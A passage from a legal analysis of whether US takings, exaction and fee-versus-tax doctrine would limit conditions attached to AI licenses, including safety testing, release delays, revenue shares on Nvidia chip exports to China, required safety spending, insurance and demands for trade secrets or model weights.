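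A permit condition can address a harm the project would cause and still demand too much. Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing supply store in Tigard, Oregon, and pave its parking lot. The city asked for about a tenth of her property for a public greenway along a creek and a pedestrian and bicycle path. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court agreed that paving increases runoff and that a bigger store attracts traffic, so the nexus existed. But the city had not shown why the land it wanted for flood control had to be open to the public, and it had found only that the path "could" offset some of the extra traffic.

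*Dolan* added the requirement of rough proportionality between the demand and the harm that the project would cause. Officials don't need precise mathematics, but they must make "some sort of individualized determination", and they carry the burden of proof. That burden may matter more to an AI agency than the wording of the standard. Courts normally presume that a regulation is valid and make the challenger prove otherwise. If the evidence about a model's dangers is thin on both sides, a developer who would lose under ordinary review would therefore win under *Dolan*.

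*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) widened the test in two ways. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of a mostly wetland property in Florida and offered to give up development rights on the other 11 or so. The water district said it would approve the project only if he built on a single acre or paid for restoration work on public land several miles away. It denied the permit when he declined. All nine justices agreed that the test applies when an agency denies a permit because the applicant rejected its condition, since an agency could otherwise avoid review by withholding permits until applicants accepted unlawful conditions.

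The justices held 5 to 4 that the test also covers demands for money. Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights law firm, represented Koontz, and its paper *The constitutionality of legislatively imposed exactions* describes the decision as treating money as property "just like land". That description is a little broader than the holding, since Alito's majority opinion stressed that the payment was tied to one particular piece of land.

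Many state courts still exempted demands from the exaction test if they were set by a legislature rather than by an official bargaining with one applicant. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended this exemption in *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024). George Sheetz and his wife wanted to put a small prefabricated house on their land in rural California. The county charged them a $23,420 traffic fee, set by a schedule based on the type and location of a development, without estimating how much traffic the house itself would add.

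Barrett wrote for the Court that the Takings Clause, the Fifth Amendment's compensation requirement, does not distinguish between branches of government. Early American legislatures took land by statute and paid for it, so if anything they were the clause's main target. Barrett's example of abuse was a planning commission that will approve a house only if the owner lets it hold its annual holiday party in the backyard. Demanding that the owner pay for the party at a local pub instead would be just as bad.

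Congress therefore can't protect an AI license condition from a takings claim by writing it into the statute. The same rule applies to Congress because the Fifth Amendment bound the federal government long before courts applied it to states and counties.

### Conditions on a whole class

The Court was unanimous in *Sheetz* partly because it left the hardest question open. The *Dolan* test calls for an individualized determination, but a legislature usually sets conditions for a whole class of applicants, and the Court did not decide how the test applies to those conditions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote separately that the decision did not prohibit fees based on "reasonable formulas or schedules" for classes of development. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the test must be the same whether the government burdens one owner or thousands, just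 as a restriction on speech is no more acceptable because it silences a large group.

Legal Planet's *Takings Between the Sheetz* (2026) shows why the disagreement matters. A school-building fee on every new home is reasonable, because more homes generally mean more children. But if the new homes are a retirement community, whether the fee is proportional depends on whether the class is "housing" or "senior housing", and the justices have given no rule for choosing. In 2000, Florida's supreme court struck down a school fee on a development that did not allow children.

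AI bills define classes too, and two models above the same computing threshold can differ greatly in the knowledge they contain. A developer that removed all dangerous biology from its training data but still had to meet conditions aimed at bioweapons could compare itself to the retirement community. The agency might justify the conditions for the class as a whole under Kavanaugh's approach, but it would have to justify them for that model under Gorsuch's.

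A compromise may be possible. The Regulatory Review's *Legislative Exactions* cites a parks ordinance in King County, Washington, that the state's supreme court upheld. The legislature made a general finding that new development creates a need for parks, and a formula based each developer's contribution on the need its own project created. An AI statute could similarly tie its heavier demands to a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, and use computing power only to determine whose models must be tested.

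### The sequel in California

The case went back to the California Court of Appeal. The Regulatory Review had suggested that the court might resolve it by holding that a traffic fee is not an exaction. But on 29 July 2025 the court held that the fee was an exaction and upheld it.

Hodges (2026), one of the lawyers on Sheetz's losing side, writes in *Sheetz after Sheetz* that the court accepted the county's formula because it rested on traffic studies, growth projections, geographic zones and estimates of the trips that each class of development generates. La Fetra, Deerson and colleagues, in *Reply in Support of Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a brief for Sheetz, object that the court replaced *Dolan* with California's older "reasonable relationship" test. Under that test, a government must show that it used a valid method to estimate the overall effect of a type of development, and the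 owner must then prove that the fee is unjustified.

The most damaging fact for the county is that, according to La Fetra and colleagues, it had moved hundreds of millions of dollars in road costs from new businesses to new homes because it feared deterring the businesses. It justified this with a survey that found population growth is one of several reasons a business might locate there. That shift comes close to making one group pay for harm that another group causes, which the rough proportionality requirement is meant to prevent. The appeals court thought Sheetz had raised this argument too late, but also rejected it on the merits.

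The California Supreme Court then took the unusual step of ordering the opinion "depublished", which left the result in place but prevents other litigants from citing it as precedent. According to the U.S. Supreme Court docket, *No. 25-958* (2026), the California court acted on 12 November 2025 and Sheetz's second petition followed on 9 February 2026. The petition raised two questions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Sheetz v. El Dorado, California* (2026): whether a government must prove proportionality with evidence or may rely on its legislative process, and whether a fee on homes can be proportional when it pays for the effects of businesses.

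The U.S. Supreme Court denied the petition on 15 June 2026. The denial was not a ruling on the merits, so both questions remain open nationally. In California, published precedent tends to favor owners. Hodges notes that *Alliance for Responsible Planning v. Taylor* still binds lower courts. In that case, an appeals court struck down another part of the same county's program because it charged developers for more than their own impact.

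El Dorado also agreed to refund about $9.5 million in traffic fees from 2015 and 2016, a period that includes Sheetz's payment. The refunds came from a separate lawsuit in which a court ruled that the county had not made findings required by a state statute. So far, that lawsuit has secured more money for El Dorado owners than the constitutional victory has.

### Would a direct order be a taking?

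Most disputes over AI safety concessions will not reach the questions of nexus or proportionality. As Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained in a concurrence in *Sheetz*, joined by Justice Jackson, the exaction test applies only if the demand would be a taking requiring compensation had the government imposed it directly, outside the permit process. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine prevents officials from getting indirectly what they may not order directly. If they could have ordered the same thing without paying, the applicant has given up no constitutional right.

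The demands in *Nollan* and *Dolan* were clearly takings if imposed outright, because a government that orders an owner to let the public cross private land has taken an easement. For AI licenses, the answer depends on whether the agency restricts what a developer does with its property or makes the developer surrender some of it. A developer that must test a model for help with cyberattacks, or wait 90 days before releasing it, still owns the model, controls who may use it, and can sell access later. A developer that must hand the government a copy of the model's weights has given something up. The Court automatically treats a physical appropriation of property as a taking, however small, but judges restrictions on use by a much more forgiving standard.

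That standard comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it, and the city refused under its landmarks law. The Supreme Court considered how much the restriction hurt the owner economically, how far it interfered with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and what kind of government action it was. The Court found no taking. The owner could still run the station at a profit, as it had for decades, and the city had not seized or occupied anything.

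Owners rarely win under *Penn Central*. The Supreme Court has upheld land-use restrictions that cut a property's value by 75 percent and, in one case, by more than 90. An ordinary testing requirement would reduce a model's value by far less. A long delay would be more serious, because a frontier model loses much of its commercial value once competitors release better ones. But in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court applied the *Penn Central* factors to a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe and found no taking. It did suggest that courts should be skeptical of bans lasting more than a year.

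A developer's expectations would depend heavily on timing. One that spent billions on a model when no license existed could say that Congress changed the rules afterward, but one that started training after a licensing act passed would have trouble claiming surprise. The kind of government action also matters. A rule meant to prevent mass casualties is among the easiest regulations to defend, unless the agency applies it to one disfavored company and leaves similar models alone.

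A developer would have the strongest takings claim against a permanent ban on releasing a finished model. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is normally a taking, and courts don't need to weigh other factors. But the Court distinguished land from personal property. It reasoned that because states have long controlled commerce closely, owners of personal property ought to know that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale. A model is much closer to goods than to land. Its owner might also still be able to use it internally, unless the ban covered that too.

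| If the government simply ordered it | Effect on the developer's property | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Run a named safety test before release | Restricts use and adds some cost | *Penn Central*; a taking is very unlikely |
| Hold back a release for several months | Delays use | *Penn Central*; the length of the delay matters |
| Never release the model | Removes most of its commercial value | Probably *Penn Central*; the developer's strongest claim about use |
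| Hand over a copy of the weights | Surrenders valuable property | Possibly an automatic taking, with special rules for information |
| Admit government staff to the premises | Limits the right to keep others out | An automatic taking in some cases, with exceptions for inspections |

For a test or an ordinary delay, then, a court would have no reason to apply *Nollan* and *Dolan* at all. The agency would not have to show that the burden was roughly proportional to the risk of that particular model. Its statute and the First Amendment would still limit it. (Payments are harder to place in this scheme, because governments may tax without compensating anyone.)

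### Whether the test applies beyond land

If a demand passes Sotomayor's threshold, for instance because the agency wants property outright, a court would still have to decide whether the exaction test applies to a license unrelated to land. The Supreme Court has never said that it does, and all four of its main cases concerned building.

The argument for extending the test starts from its source, the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. Hodges and La Fetra (2025), in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, stress that the test is "a special application" of that doctrine, which covers jobs, grants and trucking certificates as well as building permits. Barrett's opinion in *Sheetz* quoted an earlier statement that the Takings Clause protects private property "without any distinction between different types", and it repeated *Dolan*'s complaint about treating property as a "poor relation" of other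 rights. Given that language, it would be odd for a house to have more protection than a factory's machines.

The practical worry behind the test also applies strongly to AI licenses. The Court explained in *Koontz* that a landowner will probably accept an unreasonable demand if the permit is worth more than the thing demanded. A company waiting to release a model on which it has spent a billion dollars would accept much heavier demands than a landowner would.

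Property-rights groups have so far tried to extend the doctrine within land cases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported Sheetz in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Boden and Cavedon, 2023). In 2026 it backed owners in the New York neighborhoods of SoHo and NoHo, where city zoning rules charge them for converting artists' live-work apartments into ordinary homes. New York's highest court held in January that a demand for money triggers the test only if it stands in for a demand for land. *Brief for the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry, Greenberg and Coleman, 2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review whether the Constitution's protection is limited in this way. The Court declined on 13 October, according to its docket for *No. 25-1187* (2026). In New York, at least, the test does not even cover every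 payment for a land-use permit, so it is difficult to argue that it already covers AI.

The Court's language mostly supports the narrow view. In *City of Monterey v. Del Monte Dunes* (1999), it noted that it had not extended *Dolan*'s proportionality test beyond the special context of land-use exactions. *Sheetz* refers throughout to "land-use permits" and "land-use interests". *Nollan* also offers a reason to treat land differently, since it describes building on one's own property as a right rather than a government benefit, even though the owner needs a permit.

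That reason may not exclude AI. Training a model on one's own computers was lawful without permission before anyone proposed a license, so a developer could argue that a licensing act limits an existing freedom, as zoning does. The government would answer that the license gives access to a regulated market. The Supreme Court accepted that kind of argument in a case about pesticides but rejected it in one about raisins. Both decisions bear mainly on demands for company data.

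The law professors Lee Anne Fennell and Timothy Mulvaney object to extending the test even as far as *Sheetz* did. In Legal Planet's summary of their main argument, which the Yale Law Journal published in 2026, the test required an individual assessment because it existed to stop officials from extorting individual applicants. A general law involves no bargain with an individual applicant, they argue, so the test doesn't suit it. Fennell and Mulvaney add that the reasoning in *Sheetz* has no stopping point and moves policy choices from legislatures to courts. Fennell warned in earlier work that the idea of a "bargain" can't limit the test, because officials can describe almost any land-use rule as one.

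That warning is persuasive for licensing in general. States require doctors to keep studying, drivers to buy insurance and restaurants to install expensive ventilation. If each of these requirements were an exaction, judges would have to compare its cost with the harm caused by a typical doctor, driver or restaurant, and the government would lose whenever the figures were uncertain. Sotomayor's threshold question removes part of the concern, because most of these duties would not be takings if a legislature imposed them directly. It doesn't help with duties to pay, because nobody has explained convincingly how to tell a fee from a tax.

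Legal Planet predicts less disruption than its tone suggests. If courts require only a reasonable connection and a rough fit, governments can usually show both. It cites a 2001 article which found that when local governments did the analysis *Nollan* and *Dolan* require, they discovered they had been charging too little and raised their fees.

Lower courts have considered a few demands for things other than land, but they have not settled whether the test applies to them. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to apply the test to the city of West Linn, Oregon, which had required a developer to build public works away from its own property. The court reasoned that the city had demanded construction work and materials, not land. *Koontz* undercut that reasoning two years later by applying the test to demands for money to fund off-site work. In 2014 the same appeals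 court applied the test to personal property when it upheld a federal program that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), but it treated the program as an outright taking of raisins and did not use the exaction test.

A trial judge deciding today whether the test applies to an AI license would probably decline to extend it and leave that step to the Supreme Court. The developer would have reason to appeal, because the Court ruled for the property owner in all four main cases, and each decision after *Nollan* made the test stricter or broader. The Court's refusals to hear the California and New York cases in 2026 show that it is not eager to extend the test now, but they don't prevent it from doing so later.

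### A building permit for a data center

The exaction test plainly applies to one kind of permit that AI companies already depend on, the local permit to build a data center. Suppose a company wants to build a data center beside a two-lane county road for a tenant that trains frontier models. The county's engineers expect all the new development along the road to add 1,000 vehicle trips a day, 300 of them from the data center. Widening the road will cost $10 million. The county asks the company for a strip of land worth $1 million and a payment of $2 million.

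This demand should survive the test. The test applies because it would be a taking if the county simply ordered the company to give up the land, with no permit at stake. There is a nexus because traffic is a harm that could justify refusing the permit, and a wider road would reduce it. The company would bear 30 percent of the cost for causing 30 percent of the added traffic, and the county has made an individual estimate to support that share. If the county asked for the whole $10 million, the company would be paying for its neighbors' traffic and could expect to win a challenge. Much of a data center's traffic comes during construction, so the company might also challenge an estimate that treated traffic from the busiest building months as permanent.

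Suppose the county also wants the tenant to promise to test every model for bioweapons risk before release. Intuitively, this condition is far worse than the road payment. A model trained in the building is no more dangerous to the county's residents than the same model trained in another state, and land-use officials have no expertise in judging the tests. The demand has no nexus to any ordinary reason for refusing a building permit.

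Yet the exaction test probably would not apply to it. A direct order to run safety tests restricts how the tenant uses its models but takes no property, so under Sotomayor's threshold question a court would not reach nexus. The test covers government attempts to get property for free, and a promise about software isn't property in that sense. The company would need another objection, most obviously that counties have only the powers their state gives them, and a power to regulate land seldom includes a power to regulate software. It could also argue that a state or federal AI law displaces local rules on the subject.

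The county would have a much weaker case if it asked for something tangible. For example, it might require the tenant to reserve 5 percent of the data center's computing capacity for free use by public researchers who study AI safety. Like the backyard holiday party in Barrett's example, this would give outsiders the use of private property. A court would very likely find that the county had demanded property with no connection to the building's effects. If the county asked for $5 million for a safety research fund instead, the result would probably be the same in most states under *Koontz*. In New York the company might lose, because the payment would not be a substitute for land.

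The county's lawyers might then suggest offering the permit in exchange for either the $3 million road contribution or the reserved computing capacity. Under *Koontz*, an applicant who has at least one lawful option has not faced an unconstitutional condition, even if the other options would be unlawful on their own. The company could not object that the computing option lacked a nexus, because it could pay for the road instead. A tenant with idle machines might prefer to give up the computing time.

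## License fees, revenue shares and required safety spending

When a federal agency charges money for a license, the exaction test is usually a smaller obstacle than the constitutional rule that only Congress has the power to tax. Congress often lets agencies set fees, which pay for something the agency does for the license holder. But an agency may collect a tax, which raises money for public purposes, only if Congress has clearly provided for it. A payment can be an exaction, as in *Koontz*, but the exaction test does not cover ordinary taxes and user fees because they are not takings.

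### What a fee may pay for

In the early 1970s the FCC started charging cable television systems 30 cents a year per subscriber, about half of 1 percent of their subscription revenue. It set the rate to recover the estimated $1.1 million a year it spent regulating cable. It relied on a 1952 statute, still in force, that lets any federal agency charge a fair fee for a license or other service. Under the statute, agencies must consider their costs, the "value to the recipient" and the public interest.

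In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC, which had billed the cable industry for the whole cost of supervising it. Justice William O. Douglas explained for the majority that a fee is charged for a voluntary act, such as applying to practice medicine or build a house, and pays for a benefit that the rest of society doesn't share. A legislature can tax people according to their ability to pay, regardless of benefit. Douglas wrote that some of the FCC's supervision costs must have benefited the public "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure". The Court therefore read the 1952 statute as allowing only charges based on value to the recipient. In a companion case about power companies, the Court required an identifiable recipient and a measurable unit of service, which ruled out annual charges on a whole industry.

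An AI agency whose own statute didn't mention fees could still use the 1952 law to bill a developer for evaluating its model, but it would have trouble billing developers for general research on catastrophic risk. Some lawyers read the law more broadly. Elliott argues in *EPA's Existing Authority to Impose a Carbon "Tax"* that it already lets EPA charge companies for using the public's air to dispose of carbon dioxide. But a developer that trains a model on its own computers isn't obviously using any public resource.

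Congress can let an agency recover more by making its intention clear. A 1986 statute directed the Transportation Department to recover the cost of two pipeline safety programs from pipeline operators. Mid-America Pipeline paid its first bill of $53,023.52 under protest. It argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress could delegate the power to tax only with unusually strict instructions.

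In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It saw no need to decide whether the charge was a fee or a tax, because the ordinary nondelegation rule applies to both. The pipeline statute easily satisfied that rule because it limited who paid, how the money was spent and how much was collected. Only operators covered by the safety laws had to pay, and the department could spend the money only on administering those laws. The department had to base the charge on pipeline mileage, volume carried or revenue, and it could not collect more than 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated for the programs.

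Nuclear plant owners were challenging a similar charge at the time. According to a Justice Department brief (1988), they argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could recover only the cost of services that gave value "directly to identifiable beneficiaries". *Skinner* undermined most of that argument, and Congress now requires the commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates.

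A numerical cap like the one for pipelines is prudent, but the Constitution doesn't require it. In *Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case about the telephone subsidy fund, the Court upheld contributions for which Congress had set no maximum. The Congressional Research Service notes that the appeals court in that case had found that the contributions had none of the usual characteristics of a fee.

### Whether a power to license includes a power to raise money

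A licensing act might let an agency regulate frontier models and attach conditions to licenses without mentioning money. Officials might then reason, much as Holmes did about the policeman, that the power to refuse a license includes the power to sell one.

The government made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) and lost. The emergency statute at issue allows the president to regulate or prohibit imports and exports "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". President Trump had used it to put tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from nearly every country. The government argued that a tariff is less extreme than the bans the statute expressly allows. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the listed powers because they raise revenue for the Treasury.

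Roberts also noted that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It had conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it. And because the emergency statute covers exports as well as imports, reading "regulate" to include taxation would have made the statute partly unconstitutional.

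Officials who wanted to charge for AI licenses would rely on *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the president impose license fees on imported oil. But the statute in *Algonquin* let the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and a neighboring provision mentioned duties. In *Learning Resources*, the Court stressed both facts and declined to extend *Algonquin*. A clause allowing "conditions necessary for safety" would probably support required tests, but it should not support a charge meant to raise revenue.

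### The government's share of Nvidia's sales

The best-known attempt to charge for an AI-related license involves chips. American companies need an export license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that this requirement covered the H20, a less powerful chip the company sold there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. That August, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported that the two companies would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses.

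The government never turned the 15 percent demand into a rule. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of payment but had published no regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia also warned in a securities filing that a request for a revenue share could lead to litigation. By early 2026, Nvidia had earned about $60 million from H20 sales under the licenses, so the government's share would have been about $9 million. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to House investigators on 2 December 2026 that the company had paid nothing. He also testified that Nvidia believed the export control statute and the Constitution both barred such fees, according to Bardella (2026) in *THE AGENDA*.

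In December 2025 Trump announced a 25 percent revenue share for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, with similar terms for AMD and Intel. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told House investigators that he had countered Trump's opening demand of 50 percent with 15, then accepted 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

A proclamation of 14 January 2026 turned the 25 percent share into an import duty. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) explains that the license terms require H200s, which are made in Taiwan, to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the duty applies when they enter. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research and virtually every other domestic use, so in practice only the chips bound for China are taxed. Representative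 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called this a workaround, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026).

The duty may have raised very little. Files released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. But MLex (2026) reported in May that Beijing had not formally approved the imports, and Nvidia's August forecast still included no revenue from data center computing in China.

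Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export license application. The original 15 percent demand looks like a plain violation, since the companies were to pay to get licenses. The government could defend the later duty by arguing that importers owe it at customs under a separate law, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which the Court interpreted in *Algonquin*.

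Dong replies that the government has only changed where it collects the money. Section 232 lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, and these imports exist only because the government ordered the detour. Dong has the better argument, but courts have usually given presidents wide latitude under section 232, and *Learning Resources* did not change that.

**The ban on export taxes.** The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state, and Congress cannot waive it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the clause does not prohibit user fees, so the government could argue that the payment is a user fee. To distinguish a fee from a tax, courts ask whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it matches the services the government provides. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value has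 no connection to the cost of reviewing a license. By Bardella's account, Teter testified that the stated reason for the H200 charge was to bring more money to the Treasury, which also makes the charge look like a tax.

The H20 ships directly from Taiwan, so the government could argue that it is not exported "from any State". The Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument. Sending the H200 through the United States helps the government avoid the ban on license fees, but it weakens this defense against the constitutional claim.

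Nobody seems to have sued over the charge by late January 2026, when Dong urged someone to do so. Nvidia had little reason to, since it would rather hand over a quarter of its Chinese sales revenue than have no Chinese sales, and Huang called access to China "a big gift". Cameron reports that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia would "of course comply" with the same charge on its newer Blackwell chips. The Chinese buyers also have little reason to sue, because they want the chips more than a refund.

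Others could sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers when those customers can buy chips, and states that collect less tax from Nvidia, but they would face procedural obstacles. The export control statute rules out ordinary APA review, so anyone challenging the bureau's actions would have to show that the bureau plainly violated a clear prohibition, or bring a constitutional claim. A case against the import duty would probably belong in the Court of International Trade, which *Learning Resources* held was the right court for the tariff challenges.

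An AI developer waiting for permission to release a model would have much the same incentives as Nvidia. The law on fees is fairly strict, but it does little for a company that would rather pay a fee than challenge it. Charging for licenses may also weaken safety policy, because an agency that earns a percentage of a model's revenue has a reason to approve the model. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that if the chip sales threatened national security, the government should prohibit them instead of making money from them.

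### Hypothetical: $100 million in costs or 1 percent of revenue

Suppose five developers hold AI licenses and have combined revenue of $50 billion a year. The office that oversees them costs $100 million a year. Congress could divide that cost equally, so that each developer pays $20 million, or charge each developer 1 percent of its revenue, which would raise $500 million in total.

| Charge | Money raised per year | If the licensing act doesn't mention fees | If the act clearly authorizes the charge |
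|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million from each developer | $100 million | Doubtful, because part of the cost benefits the public | Lawful under *Skinner* |
| 0.2 percent of revenue | $100 million | Doubtful for the same reason | Lawful under *Skinner* |
| 1 percent of revenue | $500 million | Unlawful, because only Congress can tax | Probably lawful as a tax |

The 1 percent charge would be harder to defend because it would raise five times what the office costs. A cap like the one in *Skinner* would stop collection at $105 million. If the developers' revenue doubled, the charge would raise $1 billion even if the office did no extra work. Any money beyond the office's costs would have to go to something other than oversight, and an agency that collected it without clear authority from Congress would be imposing a tax.

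The charge can be based on revenue, as the pipeline statute also allowed. A charge of 0.2 percent of revenue would exactly cover the office's costs, and it may be fairer than equal shares. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would pay $2 million instead of $20 million, while one with $30 billion would pay $60 million. Congress could also charge each developer the actual cost of evaluating its models and divide the remaining costs among developers in proportion to revenue.

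Congress may still prefer the larger sum, for example to pay for safety research at universities. It could impose a 1 percent tax, but the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. Schiff's MONITOR Act is a Senate bill, so adding a general tax on developers to it would be risky. The Supreme Court has held that a charge funding a particular program is exempt from that rule, so a charge limited to the office's budget would be safer. Developers with foreign customers might also challenge a charge on revenue under the Export Clause, although it is unclear whether selling access to a model over the internet counts as exporting an "article".

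### Spending on safety research

A license might also require a developer to spend its own resources on safety, such as by using 10 percent of its computing power for safety research. This would not be a tax, because the government would receive nothing. A developer that kept control of its machines and research would probably have only a weak takings claim under *Penn Central*. Its best argument would be that the licensing act didn't authorize the condition. It could also challenge the agency's choice of 10 percent instead of 5 or 20, and the agency would need evidence that the extra research reduces risk.

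Health insurance offers a precedent for required safety spending. The Affordable Care Act requires insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premium revenue, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality, or pay rebates to customers. Congress wrote the percentages into the statute, so regulators did not have to rely on a general clause for the authority to impose them. They still had to define which expenses counted. Safety research would be harder to define, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to customers.

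The agency would also have to specify what the percentage applies to. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Because its computing power was growing quickly, this was much less than 20 percent of what it would use during those years. A license condition would need to specify a period, a measure of computing power and the activities that count toward the percentage, and it should probably cover rented machines.

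The legal risk increases if outsiders benefit, as in the county's demand for free computing capacity. A required payment to a private safety fund would be harder to classify. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it stopped employing them. Four justices called this a taking. Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote because he thought such severe retroactive liability violated due process. He agreed with the four dissenters that a duty to pay money is not a taking when no specific property is involved. A fund that charged only for future licensed activity would avoid most of the retroactivity problem.

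### Insurance and financial guarantees

A license could require a developer to show that it can pay for harm its models cause. This would fit well with the liability rule in the SAFE draft, because liability means little if a company goes bankrupt after a disaster.

Congress already requires companies to show they can pay for the damage some dangerous activities might cause. A company that wants a federal license to launch a rocket must generally carry insurance or show other financial resources to cover the largest loss that the Federal Aviation Administration considers reasonably likely. The statute caps this amount at $500 million for claims by outsiders. The agency calculates the amount for each license, so a company would have difficulty calling the requirement arbitrary.

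That calculation would be much harder for an AI model. Engineers can estimate where pieces of a failed rocket might land, but nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model will help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. Insurers might refuse to cover the risk or exclude the worst events. If the license required full coverage anyway, private insurers would in effect decide which models the public could use. The statute for nuclear plants partly addresses this problem by tying the required private insurance for large reactors to what is available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. It also requires all the reactor owners to contribute to a pool after a serious accident, and limits their total liability.

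Congress could copy that arrangement for AI, with private insurance for smaller losses and a shared pool for larger ones. With only five licensees, though, the pool would be small, and a careful developer might have to pay for a competitor's mistake. Developers could also post a bond or obtain a bank guarantee. Either would be easier to defend than an equally large fee, because developers would keep the money unless their models caused harm.

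## Demands for trade secrets, training data and model weights

Frontier developers keep some information secret, including what data they train on, how they clean it, and the weights of the finished model. US law treats such information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. A licensing agency will want some of it, because officials can hardly judge a model's dangers without knowing how the company built and tested it. Unlike the money a developer pays for a license, a secret can't be recovered once the agency has published it.

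The closest precedent for such a demand is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about licenses to sell pesticides.

### What Monsanto had to give EPA

Companies must register a pesticide with EPA before selling it, and they must submit test data with the application. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its health, safety and environmental data, and it kept the results under tight security. It objected to a 1978 law that let EPA release the safety data to the public and rely on Monsanto's data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, so that the competitor did not have to repeat the tests.

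The Court held for the first time that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law recognizes as property. A trade secret is valuable because others can't use it, so its owner loses the property once rivals can, even if the data remain useful to the owner. But whether EPA had taken property depended on what Congress had told applicants when they submitted the data, and Congress had changed the rules twice.

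| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | If EPA published the data or used them for a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide statute did not address disclosure of safety data; a general criminal law penalized unauthorized disclosure by federal employees | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Applicants could mark data as trade secrets, which EPA could not publish or use for a competitor without consent | A taking, unless the competitor's payment covered the loss |
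| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could publish safety data; applicants had ten years of exclusive use for new active ingredients, and a right to payment from competitors until year 15 | No taking |

The third period matters most for a new licensing act. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the Court that giving up data in return for a registration "can hardly be called a taking" as long as the applicant knows the terms on which it submits the data and those terms are "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest". This test is much easier for the government to pass than the nexus and rough proportionality tests, which the Court developed in later cases about land.

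Monsanto argued that the 1978 law made it give up a constitutional right in exchange for a government benefit. Blackmun replied that companies in a field that had long worried the public had to accept such burdens, and that Monsanto had gone on developing pesticides and submitting data after 1978. The Court also assumed that a company could keep its data and sell only abroad. Refusing to share secrets would be a more realistic choice for an AI developer if the license covered releasing a model rather than training one. Without a release license, the developer could still use its model in-house, if the law allowed it. Without a training license, it would have no model unless it built one abroad.

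Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on the data from the earliest period. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law then in force, prohibited federal employees from publishing the data, and the government's policy had been to keep them confidential. She thought a promise of secrecy should count even if Congress put it outside the pesticide statute, since Monsanto was "well served by lawyers who undoubtedly do read the Code". She would have asked the trial court for more facts about EPA's use of the data for competitors, because the Trade Secrets Act probably didn't cover use inside the agency.

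O'Connor's argument about publication is hard to answer, but the majority's rule is the law. That rule affects any developer that voluntarily gives CAISI information before Congress passes a licensing act. A developer with an express promise of confidentiality is in a position like Monsanto's in the middle period. A developer that relies only on the Trade Secrets Act may have no takings claim if Congress later authorizes publication.

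### Raisins and cigarettes

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government relied on *Monsanto* to argue that by choosing to sell raisins, growers accepted the condition that they set aside part of their crop, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. Chief Justice Roberts answered that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit that the government may withhold until the seller gives up a constitutional right. He distinguished *Monsanto* because it concerned a license to sell hazardous chemicals on condition that the seller disclose information about the hazard, and raisins "are not dangerous pesticides."

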